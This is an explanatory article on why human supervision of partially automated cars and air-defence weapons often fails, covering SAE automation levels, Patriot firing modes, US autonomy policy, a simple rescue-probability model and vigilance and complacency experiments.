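# Human supervision of partially automated cars and weapons, and why handovers fail

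## What it means to supervise an automated car or weapon

In supervisory control, a machine performs a task while a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes when needed. Airline pilots and power-station operators have worked this way for decades. So does a driver who watches the road while the car steers and brakes itself along a motorway, or an operator who watches a screen while an air-defence system selects and fires on incoming targets. Either person may go for weeks with nothing to correct, then have only a few seconds to catch a mistake by the machine.

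Carmakers and armies count on the human supervisor as a safeguard. This may not work well, because people are poor at watching for rare events, and a machine's errors become rarer as it improves. Supervision is only nominal when the person formally responsible for intervening lacks the attention, information, time or skill to do so reliably.

### Who watches and who responds in an automated car

The common terms for automated cars come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. Its scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The troublesome handovers between car and driver happen at Levels 2 and 3.

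In Level 2 driving, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible for responding. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the driver as performing all the rest of the driving task, including detecting hazards and failures of the automation. Some Level 2 systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, let drivers take their hands off the wheel but still require them to watch the road.

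In Level 3 driving, the car drives itself under set conditions and the person may look away. But they must take over when the car issues a takeover request, which is a signal to resume driving within a limited time. SAE calls this person the "fallback-ready user". A Level 4 car must bring itself to safety without such a person. The line between the two levels evidently confused people, because clarifying it was the main change SAE International announced in *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

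SAE International excludes systems that only alert the driver to hazards from its levels of driving automation, because they automate none of the driving and leave the driver's role unchanged. Adding a warning chime therefore does not raise a car's level. A driver who reads messages in a Level 2 car until something beeps is treating it as Level 3, without the takeover request that makes looking away tolerable at Level 3.

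Test drivers do much the same job. A company developing a self-driving car puts an employee behind the wheel to watch the road and take control if the software makes a mistake. Even if the company intends the finished car to operate at Level 4, the employee has to supervise the unfinished one as a Level 2 driver would. Uber's test driver was doing this job in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 when the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

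### In the loop and on the loop

Military writers classify human supervision differently. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with US Army air defence. His main example is the Patriot missile system, which has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer detects and classifies a target, but the system cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement, which is in-the-loop control. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it, which is on-the-loop control. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

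The two modes differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted or confused in semi-automatic mode, no missile launches and a friendly aircraft on the screen survives, whereas the same lapse in automatic mode can kill the aircraft's crew. Against an incoming ballistic missile, semi-automatic mode is the more dangerous one, because hesitation lets the warhead through. Hawley considers ballistic-missile engagements too complex and too fast for direct in-the-loop participation, which is the practical case for automatic mode. Patriot crews were using that mode in 2003 when they shot down friendly aircraft.

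The term "on the loop" can also overstate the operator's control. Hawley criticizes Patriot's automatic mode for having few "decision leverage points", places in the process where an operator can influence the computer's engagement logic. An operator with little more than a stop control is formally on the loop but may have no good moment to use that control.

The driver of a Level 2 car is on the loop, because the car carries on unless the driver stops it. Some cars put the driver in the loop for a few actions, such as a lane change that waits for the driver's confirmation.

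| Arrangement | What the person must do | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 driving | Watch the road constantly and respond to whatever the car misses | The car continues, mistake included |
| Level 3 driving | Stay ready to take over on request | The car drives until it issues a request; after that, safety may depend on a person who has not responded |
| Test driver in a developmental car | Watch the road constantly and respond to whatever the software misses | The car continues, mistake included |
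| Semi-automatic fire (in the loop) | Approve each engagement | No launch |
| Automatic fire (on the loop) | Halt any wrong engagement | The system fires |

### The steps of an intervention

Hawley charts a Patriot engagement as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. To intervene, a supervisor similarly has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and act, and then the machine has to respond. The intervention fails if any step fails, and each step adds to the total time.

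Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph, about 31 metres a second, when a stationary vehicle in its lane first becomes visible 120 metres ahead. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, stops the car in about 70 metres. The car covers the other 50 metres in 1.6 seconds, so the driver has only that long to notice the vehicle, understand the situation, decide what to do and move a foot to the pedal. A driver who brakes one second too late hits the vehicle at about 47 mph.

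A takeover request shortens this sequence because the driver does not have to notice the problem unaided. It may also come early enough for the driver to complete the remaining steps. In a silent failure, the automation errs without warning and the supervisor has to notice the error unaided. The car drifts towards a barrier, or keeps its speed behind a vehicle it has not detected, while the dashboard looks the same as before. On an air-defence screen, a false track can look like a true one. Results for takeover requests do not carry over to silent failures. A driver's good response to an alarm in a simulator is some evidence about Level 3 but little about Level 2, where the dangerous errors are the ones the car does not report.

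### Three ways of watching badly

Psychologists have separate names for three weaknesses of the human supervisor, and discussions of automation often run them together.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they keep watch. It doesn't depend on automation, and also affects a ship's lookout facing an empty sea. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" in an email that Hawley quotes.

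Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its real reliability warrants. It does not depend on fatigue or hours on watch. A wide-awake driver can be complacent in the first minute of a trip because the car handled the last fifty trips without trouble. The NTSB uses "overreliance" for a similar idea, which combines excessive dependence on the system with failure to monitor it. The concept is hard to apply because it presupposes a correct amount of checking. Someone who seldom checks a machine that almost never fails may be dividing their attention sensibly, and missing one error does not prove that they checked too little.

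The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been watching a system rather than controlling it intervene more slowly or less well. It can affect even a supervisor who looks at the right place at the right moment. The driver sees the stopped car but has lost track of the traffic alongside, and so brakes when swerving would have worked, or swerves into an occupied lane. Skills can also fade over months. The vigilance decrement and complacency mostly impair the first step, noticing, while the out-of-the-loop problem impairs the later steps, so the remedies differ. Shorter watches might keep an operator alert, but they would not restore the ability to classify a radar track by hand.

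Driver monitoring systems use sensors to estimate whether the driver is attentive and issue an alert when the driver seems not to be. Some measure steering torque, the slight twist that a hand puts on the wheel, which indicates that a hand is on the wheel but not where the driver is looking. Others estimate gaze with a camera pointed at the driver's face, but the NTSB found that Ford's system reset its distraction timer after a brief glance at the road and could not distinguish watching the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

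### What the rules require of the human

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs autonomy in US weapons. Its central requirement is that designers build weapons that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The department distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

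*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with in-the-loop control and operator-supervised weapons with on-the-loop control. The terms don't match exactly, partly because the same weapon can belong to either class depending on how a military operates it. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission while an operator only supervises, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each target.

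US policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision of the Defense Department's autonomous weapons directive, noted that the directive contained no such requirement and that the phrase appeared nowhere in department policy. The 2023 revision did not add one. Senior officials must generally approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

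Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from that review if they engage materiel targets to protect installations or crewed platforms from time-critical or saturation attacks. This exemption matters a good deal for air defence, and it covers the conditions in which a supervisor has the least time to think. The department's other requirements still apply to exempt weapons. Designers must provide controls that trained operators readily understand, with clear feedback on what the system is doing and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment, and must periodically review whether that training enables them to understand the system's limits under realistic conditions.

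These duties are sensible, but the department quantifies none of them. It sets no minimum time for an operator to intervene and no share of machine errors that an operator must be able to catch. As Just Security notes, "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition, and in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness by arguing that the right level varies with the setting. That is a fair argument against a single rule for every weapon, but the vagueness also makes it hard to show that any particular weapon falls short.

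The requirements described above come from the January 2023 version of the directive. President Trump ordered an update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), giving the Secretary of War 90 days to issue it and requiring annual reviews thereafter. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since.

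Military thinking has been moving towards on-the-loop control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes revised, unpublished targeting doctrine that officials approved in April. Its drafters foresee a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible if the doctrine concerns the future and the reply concerns the present. But in the systems the drafters foresee, people would monitor, as an operator does in automatic mode.

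The April 2021 edition of SAE J3016 still appears to be current as of 2026. It is a recommended practice that sets out who has which role, but it does not establish whether an ordinary driver can perform the driver's role. US regulators do not test this either. The NTSB reported in March 2026 that the country urgently needed standard performance requirements for driver monitoring and had no federal guidelines for how carmakers should implement Level 2 systems.

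### Three things to compare

Judging whether supervision works requires comparing how well the person alone, the machine alone, and the machine with a supervisor perform the same task. Advocates and critics of automation tend to compare only two of these. A carmaker may find that supervised cars crash less often than ordinary drivers do, but that doesn't show whether the supervisor helped. A critic may point to a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided and leave out the crashes that the machine prevented.

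The safety of a supervised machine depends largely on the rescue probability, the chance that the supervisor prevents harm when the machine errs. If this probability is above zero and the supervisor does no harm otherwise, the supervised machine is safer than the same machine alone, though it may still be more dangerous than a person driving without automation. A supervisor can also reduce safety directly, by overriding the machine when it is right, or indirectly, if the maker releases a weaker machine because a human is there to catch its mistakes. The combination could then be more dangerous than either the machine or the person alone.

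The evidence for the three cases is uneven. Ordinary driving has a vast crash record, but much of it involves older cars, and harder roads than those where people use automation. Level 2 cars have almost no record of driving unsupervised, because nobody is supposed to let them. Patriot crews have fought too few engagements to establish a reliable error rate for either firing mode.

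## Theory: when a human monitor adds safety and when it does not

The usual argument for automating a job is that people do it unreliably, but people are usually kept in charge because machines fail too. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, showed that these two ideas conflict. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators watch automatic controls and take over in abnormal conditions. Much of the later argument about cars and missile batteries follows her paper.

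### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge argued that designers who consider the operator unreliable try to replace him with automation, but designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble in the plant. Designers also automate only what they can work out how to automate, which leaves the operator with what she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

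Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly in a few actions, while a novice overshoots and then overcorrects. Someone who has spent months watching may have become a novice again, and will struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Yet the machine hands over control when something has gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. Bainbridge argued that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

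Taking over also requires knowing how the plant behaves in general and what it is doing now. Bainbridge thought that people acquire general knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned as manual operators, which their successors would never have. The same could happen to drivers who learn in cars that steer themselves. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A driver who has to grab the wheel has no time to prepare like this and must act on very little information.

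Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect unlikely faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Similarly, drivers can follow a rule to keep a hand on the wheel without paying attention to the road.

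She called such monitoring "humanly impossible", which is too strong if it means that the monitor is useless. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) makes the narrower claim that humans cannot sustain perfect attention. That may well be right, but a supervisor does not have to be perfect to be useful. A driver who catches six errors out of ten still prevents crashes, though that may not be enough.

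Bainbridge's most serious irony is that engineers install a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, and then ask a person to check its decisions. The person cannot repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was too poor for the job in the first place, it is unclear how far to trust that verdict. This problem applies fully to an operator checking a computer's classification of a fast radar track, but much less to a driver whose car is heading for a concrete barrier, since anybody looking through the windscreen can see the error.

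Her remedies depend on how fast things go wrong:

- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down.
- If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and respond.
- If failure takes only seconds and gives no warning, the machine needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.
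- For failures in between, operators can buy time with responses they have practised over and over on a realistic simulator.

She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can recover. The most successful systems, which rarely need help, may need the greatest investment in training because their operators get little practice at work. In *What Do We Tell the Drivers*, Casner and Hutchins (2019) worked towards minimum training standards for drivers of partially automated cars.

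*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that specialists treat variation in human performance as a liability to remove or control, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. Bainbridge had noticed something similar about written procedures, which cannot cover every event, so operators have to fill the gaps. A supervisor's improvisation is most useful when something happens that the machine's designers never considered, but nobody can rehearse for such events.

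### The dangerous middle ground

Hawley places current automation on a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation. He credits the phrase to a 2007 book by the design researcher Donald Norman. These systems still need people at critical moments because they are brittle, meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous situations badly, but people are poor at stepping in at such moments. Hawley therefore thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He adds that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect a fully automated weapon, and that after 35 years he is no longer sure what adequate training would be.

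In 2016, Norman made the same case for cars with Stephen Casner and Edwin Hutchins in *The challenges of partially automated driving*. In a column introducing the paper, Norman (2016) wrote that the move from manual to full automation is most dangerous when it is mostly complete. By then the automation has given drivers a false sense of security, and almost nothing happens to disturb that feeling. The United States had roughly one road death per 100 million vehicle miles in 2014. A person who drives 12,500 miles a year would take 8,000 years to cover that distance, so drivers see little in their own experience to remind them of the danger.

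The argument also depends on how much time the monitor has. Norman says airline pilots may take minutes to understand a fault, but they are highly trained and, at cruising altitude, have that time because they are five or six miles up. Drivers have far less training and may have only a fraction of a second. He estimates that a driver needs at least ten seconds to notice an anomaly and work out what is going on, and a car at 60 mph travels about 900 feet in ten seconds. He calls the legal requirement that drivers stand ready to take over "very misguided".

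The ten-second figure cannot hold for every emergency. A driver who is already looking at a stopped lorry does not need ten seconds to brake for it. The figure better suits a distracted driver in a confusing situation. Norman also corrected a mistake in the paper, which had described the 1988 crash of an Airbus A320 as a fight for control in which the automation overpowered the crew and flew into the trees. The aviation safety expert John Lauber pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown so low and with so little energy that the aircraft could not clear them. The paper's argument does not depend on this example.

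Even if both arguments are right about people, they show only that supervisors will miss many errors. Whether a supervised machine is then worse than a person alone or a machine alone depends on how many errors the machine makes.

### A simple model

Let *h* be the crash rate of a person driving alone. Let *f* be the rate of machine errors that would cause a crash if nobody intervened, so that *f* is also the crash rate of the machine alone. Let *q* be the rescue probability for such errors. Finally, *g* is the rate of crashes that the supervisor causes by intervening wrongly. The crash rate of the supervised machine is:

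*f*(1 − *q*) + *g*

The first term counts the errors that the supervisor fails to rescue, and the second counts the harm the supervisor does.

If we assume for now that supervisors never intervene wrongly, *g* is zero. Supervision then beats a person alone only if *f*(1 − *q*) is smaller than *h*, so *q* must exceed 1 − *h*/*f*. If a machine errs ten times as often as a person crashes, the supervisor has to rescue more than 90% of its errors. If it errs a hundred times as often, the supervisor has to rescue more than 99%.

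The table below lists four versions of a car, from worst to best. A person alone has 2 crashes per million miles. All the numbers are invented.

| Machine errors per million miles (*f*) | Rescue probability (*q*) | *q* needed to match a person alone | Supervised crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.6 |

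The driver and machine together are safest when the machine is at its worst. When its errors halve from 20 to 10 per million miles, the share that the driver fails to correct rises from 5% to 30%, so crashes triple from 1 to 3 per million miles. When errors halve again to 5, that share doubles to 60% and the crash rate stays the same. In general, a better machine raises the crash rate whenever the share of errors the driver fails to correct grows by a larger factor than the errors shrink.

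This effect has a limit, because a supervisor can miss at most all of the errors. Once *f* is below *h*, the car is safer than a person driving alone even if its supervisor is asleep, provided that *g* is still zero. So in this model, the danger arises when the machine is worse than a person but good enough that its supervisor stops watching.

*q* could fall as the machine improves for two reasons. First, drivers relax when nothing goes wrong, and laboratory experiments have measured how many failures people detect under more and less reliable automation. Second, engineers may fix the common, easily recognised errors first. The remaining errors would then be more sudden or stranger, and drivers would recover from fewer of them even if they watched as carefully as before.

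The 95% rescue rate in the first row is somewhat doubtful. At 20 errors per million miles, someone who drives 12,500 miles a year meets one dangerous error every four years, which is hardly enough to keep anyone alert. If drivers did rescue 95% of these errors, it would probably be because the car also made many small mistakes, such as wandering in its lane, that made them distrust it. An update that fixed the wandering but not the dangerous errors could lower *q* without lowering *f*.

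A supervisor must also notice an error, understand it, decide correctly and act soon enough. If a driver has a 90% chance of completing each step after succeeding at the previous ones, the chance *q* of correcting the error is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A supervisor who seems competent at each step may therefore still let about a third of errors through.

The model leaves out some of what supervisors do. A driver who switches the system off in heavy snow lowers *f* before any error happens, but *q* does not measure that benefit. The model also treats all crashes as equally bad. A driver might correct most of the low-speed errors in traffic jams but few of the high-speed ones on motorways, and the average *q* would then overstate the safety the driver adds.

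### Worse than one, or worse than both

Calling partial automation the worst of both worlds can mean two things. In the weak sense, the combination is worse than the better of its two parts working alone. The machines with 10 and 5 errors per million miles fit this sense, because a supervised car crashes 3 times per million miles and a person alone crashes twice. In the strict sense, the combination is worse than both the person alone and the machine alone.

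Inattention alone cannot produce the strict version. If the supervisor's only fault is failing to act, *g* is zero and the crash rate is *f*(1 − *q*), which can never exceed *f*. If a driver sleeps through the whole journey, the rate is simply *f*. Supervision raises the rate above *f* only if the supervisor's wrong interventions cause more crashes than the rescues prevent, which means that *g* must exceed *fq*.

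The best machine in the table makes 2 dangerous errors per million miles. Its driver corrects a fifth of them and so prevents 0.4 crashes. If the same driver causes 0.5 crashes by braking or swerving when the car was right, the total is 2.1 per million miles, compared with 2 for either the person or the machine alone. Supervision makes this machine less safe whenever the driver causes more than 0.4 crashes per million miles. As a machine improves, its supervisor has fewer crashes left to prevent but can still cause new ones.

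There is some evidence that supervisors do harm of this kind. Bainbridge cites research by H. W. Sinaiko, who found that people let a computer do most of the work when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. This is worrying because people with heavy loads have the least attention to spare for judging whether the computer is wrong. Hawley describes air-defence operators who distrust the automation, stay "too closely on-the-loop", and don't let it act freely enough to deal with a mass of incoming missiles. Neither observation gives a value for *g*.

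A supervised system can also perform worse than an unaided human even when the supervisor never wrongly overrides it. Bainbridge reports a study by A. R. Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer assistance than without it. The operators were making the decisions anyway, and checking the computer only added to their workload.

### Lower standards for the machine

A supervisor's presence can make the machine worse if the company uses it to justify leaving out safeguards or releasing the product early. Suppose a company would not release a driverless car until its errors fell to 2 per million miles, but would release it at 5 if a driver were watching. By the table's numbers, the supervised car crashes 3 times per million miles. If the company had waited, people would have kept driving themselves at 2 crashes per million miles, and the finished car would eventually have matched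 that rate.

The driver in this example corrects 40% of the errors and never intervenes wrongly. Supervision still leaves the public worse off than either alternative, because the decision to rely on it raised *f*. Detecting this harm requires comparing the supervised car with the machine that the company would have released if no driver had been available. Comparing the same car with and without its driver would show only that the driver helps. Uber suppressed automatic braking in its test car in Tempe, which raises the question of whether it would have kept that safeguard if it had had no driver to rely on.

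One argument for early release is that driving on real roads exposes errors that engineers would not find otherwise, so a period of supervised use may produce a safe machine sooner. This is a fair reason to test with supervisors, but it assumes that they correct enough errors in the meantime. Under Bainbridge's rule for failures that take only seconds, a company could not make up for a missing automatic response by adding a person.

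The person may be there for other reasons. Bainbridge notes that the public will not accept some high-risk systems without a human component. Hawley saw officials and developers in air defence who were confident that they had met the requirement for "positive human control" even when that meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Such a person may satisfy a rule or reassure the public while *q* stays close to zero.

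### Whether it is rational to look away

A falling *q* may not be a human failing. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that calling people complacent blames the operator for what may be "the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). Their objection allows that checking a reliable machine infrequently can be rational, because attention spent on the machine is not available for anything else. If the machine's errors become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, each check is worth a tenth as much, and a sensible person checks less often.

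Some of the evidence fits this account. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. We would expect this if operators were rationing their attention, though they might still be rationing it badly.

Judging whether monitors are complacent requires a standard of good checking. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplies one for a flight simulation in which automation handled one task and the participant handled the others. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. By this standard, participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored inefficiently, but they became more efficient with time, which is hard to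 reconcile with growing complacency. The best strategy in the model was the same however reliable the automation was, so the result does not fully justify looking away either. Once the penalties in a particular task are counted, greater reliability may not justify fewer checks.

The main objection to the rational account is that rare errors may be catastrophic. If an error becomes a hundred times rarer but the loss it causes is a hundred times greater, checking is worth as much as before. Another objection is that the driver benefits from looking at a phone, while a pedestrian may bear much of the risk.

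Drivers also cannot judge the risk well from their own experience. As a rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* miles, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n* per mile. After 50,000 trouble-free miles, a driver can rule out only rates above 60 errors per million miles, which is three times the rate of the worst car in the table. That car would get through 50,000 miles without a dangerous error about 37% of the time, and its owner would then feel just as confident as the owner of a car with a tenth of its error rate.

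Aerossurance describes a proposal by the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones to drop the word "complacency" and ask how people perceive and tolerate risk. This helps because a driver who underestimates the danger needs better information, while one who understands it and still looks away needs a different incentive or a car that requires attention. In either case, a designer who knows that reasonable people will seldom check has to use a low value of *q*, whether or not anyone is to blame.

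### Drivers and air-defence operators

The model applies to weapons if one counts wrongful engagements rather than crashes, but its inputs look quite different.

| | Driver of a Level 2 car | Air-defence operator |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Often a second or two | Very short against ballistic missiles; aircraft may allow longer |
| Frequency of errors | Dangerous errors are rare per mile, but many cars drive many miles | Engagements are rare, but a crowded sky offers many chances to misidentify a friend |
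| Independent information | The view through the windscreen | Mostly the system's own radar picture, plus outside reports if communications work |
| Cost of a wrong veto | Usually needless braking, occasionally a collision | A real missile may get through and kill the people below |

Whether a human monitor adds safety may depend most on whether they have information that doesn't come from the system. A driver can see the road without the car's help, while a weapon's operator largely sees what the system shows. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was still waiting for its communications equipment and could reach headquarters only through another battery.

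The operator's task is difficult partly because enemy missiles are much rarer than aircraft. In the first 30 days of combat in Iraq in 2003, there were nine ballistic-missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties, according to figures from a Pentagon advisory board cited by Brookings. A computer that recognised all nine attacks and mistook only one sortie in 4,000 for a missile would classify 99.975% of the sorties correctly, but it would still raise about ten false alarms alongside the nine true ones.

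An operator who vetoed all of those alarms would spare ten friendly aircraft but let nine missiles through, whereas one who vetoed none would fire on all ten aircraft and stop the missiles, assuming the interceptors hit. The power to veto is of little use unless the operator can tell the missiles from the aircraft. A driver who is unsure can often slow down without doing much harm, so caution is a much better policy on the road than in a missile battery.

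The US Army later divided the decision to fire between people and the computer, roughly according to whether people were likely to have time to make it. As of 2020, Brookings reports, crews could engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. Against ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, they could still choose automatic mode, and typically did. But this division relies on the computer to identify the type of target correctly, and in 2003 the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

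## Laboratory experiments on watching automation

In a laboratory, researchers can make a supervised machine fail on schedule and count how often people notice, whereas they might wait years for a dangerous mistake in the field. These experiments give a rough measure of the rescue probability, though their conditions differ a good deal from those on a motorway or at a missile battery.

### The clock test

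In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had British military personnel watch a clock-like device for two hours. Its pointer moved in single steps, and they had to report the double steps, which came twelve times each half hour. Participants missed roughly one in six during the first half hour and one in four after that, and they became slower to respond to the ones they caught. Since most of the decline came early, cutting the watch to one hour would have helped only a little. Noyes, in a history of vigilance research, calls the test a milestone in the study of supervisory control.

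Performance also declines over time in tasks closer to a modern operator's work. In a two-hour simulation of air traffic control, 26 men and 26 women watched 16 targets for a change that occurred ten times each half hour, and their responses slowed over the session. Researchers have also found the vigilance decrement in people who look for network intrusions, operate semi-automated trains or control industrial processes.

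Psychologists disagree about why people get worse at watching for rare signals over time. Some think the watching is hard mental work that uses up attention faster than a person can restore it (the overload account). Others think the task is too dull to hold attention, so the mind drifts (the underload account). Mackworth found that shorter working periods, breaks, feedback and, for a short time, amphetamines all improved performance. These results don't settle the question, because a break would help whether people were tired or bored. Feedback doesn't reduce the mental work, so its benefit fits the underload account better, though it might also encourage people to report signals they are unsure about.

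The two accounts suggest different designs. If watching exhausts people, carmakers should give drivers less to do, but if it bores them, a small extra task might keep them alert. Extra tasks also compete for attention, however, which mattered a great deal when researchers asked people to watch a machine instead of a clock.

### Complacency and competing tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the first, participants had to keep a moving target centred by hand and manage the aircraft's fuel while an automated routine monitored the engine instruments and dealt with malfunctions. Participants also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

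For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either about 88% or about 56% of malfunctions. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability had become much worse at noticing the automation's failures, detecting about 33% of them, compared with about 82% for the people with changing reliability.

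The number of failures does not explain this gap, because the changing routine was as reliable on average as the two constant ones taken together. More likely, seeing automation get worse from time to time reminds people to check it.

In the second experiment, participants had only the instruments to watch, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. So the poor results in the first experiment were not caused by participants being unable to see or understand the failures, or by half an hour of watching alone. People with other work took attention away from the instruments to do it, which may have been rational. Parasuraman and Riley list workload among the main influences on how well people monitor automation, along with the automation's reliability, its consistency, and how clearly it displays its state. In a car, the competing task is often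 using a phone, which is unrelated to driving.

These figures also show how a more reliable routine can lead to more missed malfunctions overall. One constant routine handled 88% of malfunctions. If participants caught 33% of those it missed, the person and the routine together missed about 8% of all malfunctions. The changing routine handled only about 72%, but participants caught 82% of the rest, so together they missed about 5%.

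*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency in both experts and novices, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Recovering after a breakdown

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris studied how people take over once they know that automation has failed. Students made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a recommendation. Some kept more control over the decisions than others. When the expert system failed, those who had depended on it more took longer to decide.

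The slower participants also had poorer situation awareness, meaning they knew less about what was happening around them. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People take in more of a situation when they make a decision themselves than when they watch a program make it, so leaving them some control reduced the loss of awareness.

This result has not been replicated consistently. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, describes a later experiment in which more automation was associated with better situation awareness and had almost no relation to how well people coped after a breakdown.

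Single experiments of this kind are small. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis in which several of them pooled 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation (the "DOA" of the title), which might range from a program that only gathers information to one that chooses an action and carries it out. They expected what they call the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves routine work but makes failures worse, as taller trees fall harder.

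The researchers ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by outcome, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the outcome always rises with automation, and −1 means it always falls.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
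| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but the evidence for worse recovery is weaker than the evidence for the rest of the effect, since only five of the nine experiments showed it. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used only the rank order of the conditions and treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. It therefore indicates the direction in which performance tends to change, but it can't be used to estimate the probability that a person will step in successfully when automation fails.

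The drawbacks of automation appeared to be greatest when it went from informing people to choosing actions for them. Among six experiments that spanned this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Only two of the six measured recovery, so the second figure is weakly supported. If it is right, Level 2 driving falls in the range where recovery is worse, because the car chooses every steering movement. An operator using semi-automatic fire still has to decide to shoot.

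A "breakdown" here meant that the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task by hand. That is closer to a takeover request than to a silent failure.

### The dispute over expert operators

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scope power-plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures manually or with one of three degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose with automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. Jamieson and Skraaning also found none of the expected effects on workload or on performance when something failed.

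Jamieson and Skraaning had been losing faith in level-of-automation models for some time. Their paper *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) presented four studies "on the road to disillusionment", against a background of nuclear-simulator research going back to the 1990s. In a reply to a critic, they argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones. They regard the behaviour of complex systems as essentially unpredictable, and so doubt that anyone can deduce how operators will perform from experiments on simpler tasks.

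Wickens and colleagues object that the automation in the nuclear experiment never failed. A valve in the plant's pressure-relief system failed to close, but the crews' computerised procedures kept working, so it is hardly surprising that using them did not make the crews worse at dealing with the fault.

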